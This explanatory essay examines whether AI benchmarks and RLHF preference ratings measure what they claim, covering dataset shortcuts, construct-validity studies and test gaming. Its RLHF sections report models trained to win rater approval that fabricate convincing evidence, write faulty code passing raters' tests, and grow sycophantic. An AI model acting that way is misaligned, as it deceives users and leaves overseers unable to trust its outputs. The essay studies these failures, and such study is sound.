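Mechanical Turk pays workers by the task, so they earn more by writing quickly. Poliak and colleagues note that nothing in the procedure encouraged workers to come up with less obvious sentences. Some reused the same sentence for many captions until Bowman and colleagues warned them not to. This looks like optimization pressure, because the researchers wanted varied sentences that required inference but accepted any sentence that fitted its label, and the workers found easy ways to write one.

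The workers were optimizing for accepted sentences, so it seems fair to call this a Goodhart failure in the making of the benchmark. But the proxy at issue here is a model's score, which none of them was trying to raise and which their sentences made invalid from the start. Asking AI developers to care less about their SNLI scores would therefore not have removed the cues, whereas different instructions or incentives for the workers might have.

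Saving effort is also only part of the explanation. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the hypotheses, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses again did far better than always choosing the most common label. Language models aren't working for pay, though they may have picked up the habits of human writers. Cues can appear even when hypotheses are generated automatically from templates. On one such dataset, Poliak and colleagues scored 87%, compared with 65% for always choosing the most common label.

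### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Developers now rarely report NLI scores for their leading models, but smaller models trained on MultiNLI still show the old failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS non-entailment items, where lexical overlap misleads. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39% and 45% on those items, better than BERT but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

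Many current benchmarks that combine text and images fail the partial-input test. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on six of them, including three that cover medical or microscopy images. In every case, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added. Random guessing, which gets 25% on four-option questions, explains only some of this. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models averaged 51% without the images, compared with 26% by chance. Adding the images raised their scores by about 21 points.

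Questions can be answerable without the image for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *MMGist* (2026) distinguishes questions whose wording gives away the answer from those a well-informed reader can answer without looking. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a way to find patterns that run through a whole benchmark, by training a model on some of the test questions without the images and then testing it on the others. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning with questions built from templates, this training raised the blind score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, it helped little, yet GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench cut a trained model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0%, but similar pruning of MMMU worked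 no better than removing questions at random.

Designers can avoid the problem, at least for the cues they check. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model recognizes that an image doesn't contain the answer. In part of one older benchmark, the question text alone perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable items, because its designers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting options. On the paper's own 300-question test, models that saw only the text or only the image scored about 48%, which is roughly chance.

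Sometimes a partial-input test exposes a problem with the labels. Several benchmarks ask a model to find the step in an AI agent's record that caused its task to fail. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failures from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of them. For the rest, the labelled step is a convention, usually the point where the agent gave up. Where few failures have a decisive step, a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. Rewording the records to hide the steps' positions would not make such a benchmark valid, because most of the failures have no verified cause to find.

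## Do today's AI benchmarks measure what they are named for?

A classifier that labels sentence pairs without seeing the premise exposes a flaw in particular test items, but a benchmark without such flaws can still fail to measure the ability it is named for. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this criticism. Its title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

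Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that represent a task or ability and that researchers share to compare methods. They object to treating a benchmark as a measure of "general" ability. Their two main examples are ImageNet, a huge set of photographs sorted by the objects in them, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that includes MultiNLI. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier datasets, and one of its creators later called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". GLUE's creators presented it as a general-purpose test of language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that the designers of both benchmarks largely used what was easily available, rather than choosing the contents according to a theory of vision or language.

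One explanation for why some benchmarks don't measure what they are named for is that the purpose of benchmarks changed. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared datasets. Their tasks were narrow and practical, so a designer could check whether the test resembled the job. Later researchers kept the format but applied it to less clearly specified goals.

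Every test is a finite sample, so the museum comparison proves less than it seems to. Koretz's 40 words can support a conclusion about a whole vocabulary because they were chosen to represent it. The stronger part of the argument is that GLUE's tasks were not sampled from any defined domain, so nobody can say how much of language understanding they leave out. Raji and colleagues don't deny that such benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

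### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how benchmark designers justify their work. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose and coded 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models.

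Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness", so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

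Many benchmark designers also reused questions written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

A review of papers can show what designers wrote, but not whether their benchmarks work. A benchmark may be sound even if its designers never argued that it was, and careful checking doesn't guarantee that one works. SNLI partly failed even though extra workers had confirmed its labels. The review's standard for evidence was also fairly low, since it could include designers' own suggestions that their benchmark better captured what users want. The share of papers that tested validity is therefore probably below 53.4%. Coding the papers also involved judgment, and when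 two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Missing evidence of validity is a good reason to distrust a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the review that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Somebody has to examine a benchmark to find out whether it fails, and the research organisation Epoch AI has begun to do this. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in its latest batch, and that four others came with too little information for a verdict.

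### How 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapting Campbell and Fiske's matrix of traits and methods. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measure. They then excluded four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose rankings were unreliable because of answer formatting.

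They calculated a rank correlation for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks to measure how similarly each pair ranked the models.

| Rankings compared | What valid names would predict | What Desai and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks with the same name | Strong agreement | Consistent agreement |
| Reasoning benchmarks against knowledge benchmarks | Weaker agreement than within each group | About the same agreement |
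| Refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks, each within its own group | Strong agreement | Often close to zero or negative |
| Gender bias on two different benchmarks | Stronger agreement than between gender and race on one benchmark | Weaker agreement |

The last row suggests that the way a benchmark is built affects the ranking more than the kind of bias it covers. Desai and colleagues tested this more directly on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key by a program, or free answers judged by another language model). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model judged the answers,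 the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-answer refusal benchmarks.

**The clearest individual failure is the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias.** In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing when information is missing. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was, on average, 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

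BBQ's test items are better evidence against it as a measure of bias than the correlations are, because anyone who reads the items can see that poor reasoning lowers the score. The correlations alone wouldn't prove the point, since the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that even a perfect measure of bias might correlate weakly with the group.

In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, a model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using details such as age, education, race and gender. It loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequalities may show larger differences and so score worse. The benchmark's rankings correlate negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than they correlate with those of other bias benchmarks.

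By contrast, OR-Bench passed as a measure of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Its correlations with other over-refusal benchmarks were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlations with benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Its designers had a fairly specific behaviour in mind, which probably helped. Models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

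Desai and colleagues warn against treating low correlations between benchmarks as proof of bad design. "Bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours, and two benchmarks can each measure a different one well. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five health signs that need not be correlated.

The paper also acknowledges that its analysis doesn't account for general ability, which complicates the result for reasoning and knowledge. The open models in its sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age across a primary school, even though they measure different skills. The correlations show that these benchmarks do little to distinguish reasoning from knowledge across a wide range of models, but the benchmarks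 might do better among models of similar overall ability.

### Does one attribute explain refusal scores?

On Borsboom's causal account, a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied this condition to one of the more promising candidates for such an attribute in AI safety, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The study used HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages results from five benchmarks. Four of its datasets seemed to concern refusal, but on three of them the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, models passed 67%.

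Near-perfect scores do not make a benchmark invalid, because it may still measure weaker models well. But it can no longer do much to show which leading model is better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had reached high or very high saturation, meaning they barely separated the top models.

HarmBench has three types of item: direct harmful requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model might do worse on one type because it lacks a separate ability, or only because those items are harder. Item response theory, which testing specialists developed for exams, can distinguish the two explanations. In its basic form, each model has a single ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a sharpness a:

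probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with a sharpness of 1 and 88% for an item with a sharpness of 2. Whatever the difficulty and sharpness, a more able model should have the better chance on every item that measures the ability. If one group of models does better on direct requests and another does better on copyright, no single value of θ per model can fit both patterns, so the analyst has to give each model more than one ability.

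Stewart and colleagues had pass-or-fail results for 81 models on 398 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the theory to the rest, and checked how much probability each version gave to the hidden results. They repeated this with five random splits. The last column below converts their error measure, log-loss, into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Version | Log-loss (lower is better) | Probability given to the actual result |
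|---|---|---|
| One ability, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The second row shows the best result for a single ability, so it is the fairest comparison for the versions with several. The version with three abilities beat it in all five splits. Ability on direct requests correlated 0.79 with ability on requests in context, but ability on copyright correlated only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with whether it recognises a request as harmful.

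When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating the remaining two types helped less. It raised the probability given to the actual results only from about 75% to 76%, although the improvement appeared in every split. They say this doesn't establish two distinct attributes. Most of the evidence against a single attribute therefore comes from the copyright items, and a HarmBench score without them may come fairly close to measuring one tendency to refuse.

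An invented example shows why the mixture matters. Both of these models pass 280 of the 398 items, so they have the same score.

| Invented figures | Direct requests passed (of 199) | Requests in context passed (of 99) | Copyright items passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 130 | 55 | 95 |

A company worried about dangerous requests should prefer A and a publisher worried about its books should prefer B, but neither can tell this from the overall score.

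Mixing the items can also produce misleading comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items, but only one item remained when they matched the models separately within each item type. They caution that matching within each type could hide real differences, because the separate ability estimates use the same items. They compared only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and counted an answer as a pass only if two language models both gave it a perfect mark. Different judges or a looser threshold might reveal a different structure.

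### Can a mixed score still be useful?

Stewart and colleagues concede that a score combining several behaviours may be good enough for ranking overall safety. More generally, someone choosing a model may not care whether its score measures one attribute, as long as high scores predict good results. Higgins and colleagues allow for this defence by distinguishing prediction from measurement. The defence needs evidence that the scores predict results, and several recent studies have looked for that evidence.

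In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied a standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden influences behind many scores, to results on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It tended to rise with a language model's number of parameters, so what looked like a measure of general ability may largely have been measuring size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and both those abilities and measurement error affect scores.

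To test it, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the hidden task from the pattern among the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using an existing method that summarises the scores, and 1.16 using the new model. Both score-based methods beat size on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence for the defence. The evidence that the new model beats the existing method is weak. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of the average advantage.

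Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data came from a leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study, including four economic ones. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran two tests:

1. The *structural* test asked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after adjusting for release date. They did not. By the rule Zhu had chosen, a single factor was enough for all 12 benchmarks.
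2. The *predictive* test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%.

The small gain in the second test was statistically reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The two tests answer different questions, although Zhu describes them as disagreeing. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the result shows that one number misses some of the information in the leaderboard, but not that economic benchmarks measure something special. Zhu says that testing for that would require hiding all four economic benchmarks together or comparing them with something outside the leaderboard.

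The 77% also implies that a single index can be useful for comparing models that are far apart but unreliable when they are nearly tied. The typical error in predicting a hidden economic benchmark from the average was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent, models with the same average will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations on that benchmark.

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, despite their similar scores on the index. No model met the standard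 on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, weaknesses that a benchmark of short questions with fixed answers would probably not reveal.

The gap is only a rough estimate, because such studies use few tasks. In an earlier round with 11 tasks, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. A 50-point difference on one of those tasks would move the average by 4.5 points. The two models also had similar index scores, 166 and 164, so the index was consistent with the task results in that round. But models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index's mathematics component but scored 164 on software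 engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1.

Another test of professional work ranks the newer models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Both results may be right, since the two tests cover different jobs. But then the label "real work" has the same problem as "reasoning", and a buyer would do better with results on work like their own.

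### Invalid, contaminated or tuned to the test?

A benchmark can give misleading scores even if it was valid when published. The model may have seen the test items during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Or its developers may have tuned it to the test by choosing training data and methods that suit the benchmark, without using the items themselves. New or secret items help with contamination, and a less predictable test may help with tuning, but neither would have made BBQ accuracy a cleaner measure of bias.

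GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has both a Goodhart failure and a use that was invalid from the start. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Models do worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that contamination, a Goodhart failure, has raised their scores. But some people also read GSM8K scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, and the benchmark never justified that conclusion, even for a model that had seen none of the questions.

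Branford and Kraft describe several cases of suspected gaming. Developers reportedly tune their models to SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by choosing training examples that closely resemble it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. This is selective reporting, which can mislead even if every score is correct. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on it. This gave OpenAI an opportunity to contaminate its results, but it isn't evidence that it did.

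*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found faulty tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, probably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the bookings unchanged. This is the clearest evidence of invalidity, because an agent that does nothing cannot have trained or tuned for the test. Most of the other evidence has more than one possible explanation.

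| Finding | Could training on the test items explain it? | Could tuning to the test explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with no clear definition (Raji and colleagues; Bean and colleagues) | No | No |
| Safety benchmarks that disagree (Desai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| BBQ items that require reasoning (Desai and colleagues) | No | No |
| Several abilities behind HarmBench scores (Stewart and colleagues) | Partly | Partly |
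| One factor that rises with size or release date (Kearns; Zhu) | Partly | Partly |
| A tie on an index and a gap at work (Hong) | Yes | Yes |
| A do-nothing agent that passes (Caban) | No | No |

Desai and colleagues' correlations are ambiguous. Training a model on one safety benchmark but not another would change its rank on only the first, so two sound benchmarks could appear to measure different things. Developers could also widen the separation in HarmBench between direct requests and copyright requests if they train models to refuse the first but focus less on the second, although HarmBench's designers combined the two types from the beginning. The general factor on leaderboards may partly reflect newer models having seen more test items, but Zhu notes that adjusting for release date removes real progress as well. Hong and colleagues suggest both kinds of cause for the gap between benchmarks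 and real work: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the benchmark.

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that assigning a failure to one of the four Goodhart types requires evidence of its mechanism, not just its symptoms. Calling a benchmark invalid from the start requires evidence too, and some can come from the benchmark's history. In 2023, the year after BBQ came out, a factor analysis had already linked BBQ more closely to reasoning than to bias. Desai and colleagues found that their overall results held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately. If later tuning had caused the problem with BBQ accuracy, the earlier models should have shown much less of it.

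## Did human preference ratings ever measure helpfulness or correctness?

A benchmark usually needs an answer key, but nobody can write one for much of what people ask of an AI assistant, such as a cover letter or advice about a difficult landlord. Developers instead show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the assistant to produce the kind of answer people choose. This method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses people's choices as a proxy for how helpful an answer is, and often for whether it is correct.

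### From a comparison to a training signal

Developers assume that every answer has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

probability that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a rival answer in place of the test item, so an answer that scores one point higher than its rival again wins 73% of the time. The gap can also be calculated from the win rate. If 75% of raters pick A, the gap is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.1. The predicted win rates depend only on the gaps between scores, so an answer can score high by beating its rivals even if none of them are good.

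Training then has three steps:

1. Raters compare many pairs of answers.
2. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score. They adjust it until its scores, put through the formula, make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.
3. The reward model scores new answers, and developers adjust the assistant to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

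*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. The person's approval is a proxy for correctness, and the reward model's prediction is a proxy for that approval. The final score measures helpfulness or correctness only if both proxies are valid.

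| Link | What has to be true | How it can fail before any optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The rater has a stable preference | The rater makes one up on the spot |
| Instructions | Rater and developer mean the same thing by "helpful" | One rater looks for information, another for emotional support |
| Checking | The rater has the knowledge and time to find errors | A wrong answer looks right |
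| Pooling | Disagreement between raters is mostly chance | Most raters share a bias |
| Reward model | It learns the reasons for people's choices | It learns a shortcut |

### Raters who disagree, with others or themselves

Pooling many ratings keeps random errors from changing which answer wins. Suppose attentive raters would pick answer A 80% of the time, but half of all raters click at random. A then wins 65% of comparisons, and its score lead shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.6 in log-odds. But if most raters share a bias, collecting more ratings only makes developers more certain of the wrong result.

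Some disagreement looks random. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons between summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The rate ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and how hard the comparison was. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing but used different words, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, one person rated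 the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ratings that vary this much don't seem to measure a stable preference.

The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

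### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters can reward correctness only if they notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to mark errors in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who saw only the overall ratings would learn little about accuracy.

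The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in the models' answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

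The crowd workers put the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They missed most of the errors in authoritative answers, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the order of their three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be.

This bias toward assertive answers was in the ratings before anyone trained a model on them. The evidence that training makes it worse is weaker. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. But the models also differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary.

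### A small preference for length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces a different bias through the whole training process. Of its three datasets, only WebGPT contains people's direct comparisons. The labels in Stack come from upvotes on a technical question site, and those in RLCD were generated automatically.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
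| Correlation between length and reward score, for answers to the same request | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |

WebGPT's raters only slightly favoured longer answers, perhaps rightly, since a longer answer can contain more information. The reward model favoured length far more strongly. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most comparisons, and that the few it was confident about tended to be ones the longer answer had won. When they trained an assistant on its scores, 98% of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

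The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. The resulting assistant beat the original in 56% of comparisons, while the assistant trained with the real reward model beat the original in 58%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may be biased towards longer answers.

The ratings were only slightly biased toward longer answers. The bias grew afterwards, but much of that growth came before anyone optimized an assistant. A reward model can therefore be a poor proxy from the start even if it learned from reasonable ratings. Balancing the data by length reduced the correlation between length and reward to about zero in Stack, but it stayed at 0.62 in RLCD.

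### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had used to train assistants to be helpful. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then ran a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to win, but no feature changed its probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

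The raters therefore valued both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote requests based on 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between an answer that corrected the user and one that agreed convincingly. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. But each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model, so this part of the study shows how judges rate text that is already heavily optimized. The 15,000 ordinary comparisons are better evidence that the bias existed before optimization.

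When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But two kinds became more common during reinforcement learning, though sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation for mixed results like these. They show that optimization increases agreement with a user's false belief when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores δ points more than every correcting answer. Optimizing with strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βδ).

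In this invented example, an assistant initially agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. If raters pick the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of δ = 0.5 between the two answers.

| Optimization strength β | Raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time | 50% of the time | 38% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
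| 4 | 65% | 20% | 3% |

Optimization turns a modest bias in the ratings into a strong habit, but it doesn't create the bias. Where raters prefer the truth, it removes sycophancy. Strong optimization can still favour sycophancy when corrections score higher on average, if a few answers that agree with the user have extremely high scores.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that didn't. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of attempts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

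Preference ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 saved versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly did not give up an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. This training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

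### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training makes ratings worse, because they knew which answers were correct. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts.

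One reading model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models.

| | Reading, ratings of similar arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| The same, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
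| The same, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Their faulty programs often passed every test a rater had written.

Wen and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, and the ratings clearly did get worse under optimization. But even before optimization, the raters in the reading task were only a little better than chance (a 50% error rate), and after one kind of training they were worse than chance. The programming raters were more accurate at the start, so that task is a better example of a Goodhart failure.

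When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled raters far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method. People were capable of judging the reading task, since the correct answers in that dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

### What a simulated gold standard leaves out

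No human judged the answers in the main experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though the paper is often cited as evidence of what happens when developers optimize too hard for human preferences. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their "gold standard". They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold-standard model's scores for the language models' answers rose at first and later fell.

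In this set-up, an answer counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. If the gold model had learned from raters who were impressed by confident errors, the smaller models would have learned to reward those errors too. Optimization would still have raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, and the curves could have looked the same. The experiment shows that a reward model's scores diverge from its source of labels under optimization, but it can't show whether human ratings tracked helpfulness in the first place.

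The researchers acknowledge this gap and give the example of raters who choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a post about the mathematics of choosing the best of n answers, that human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but sets the issue aside.

The experiment did find that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were bad proxies from the start, because they predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. A developer can catch that failure by testing the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen. The same test would not reveal a flaw in the gold standard, because the unseen comparisons would share it.

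### What ratings do well

Asking people which answer they prefer is a very direct measure when the goal is for people to like the answer. It also meets Borsboom's causal standard, since liking an answer causes a rater to choose it. Tone and clarity are goals of this kind, at least when the raters resemble the eventual users.

Ratings are more dependable when raters can easily see the property they are judging. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement between crowd workers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. When the researchers included answers to a different request, workers gave them the lower rating more than 97% of the time.

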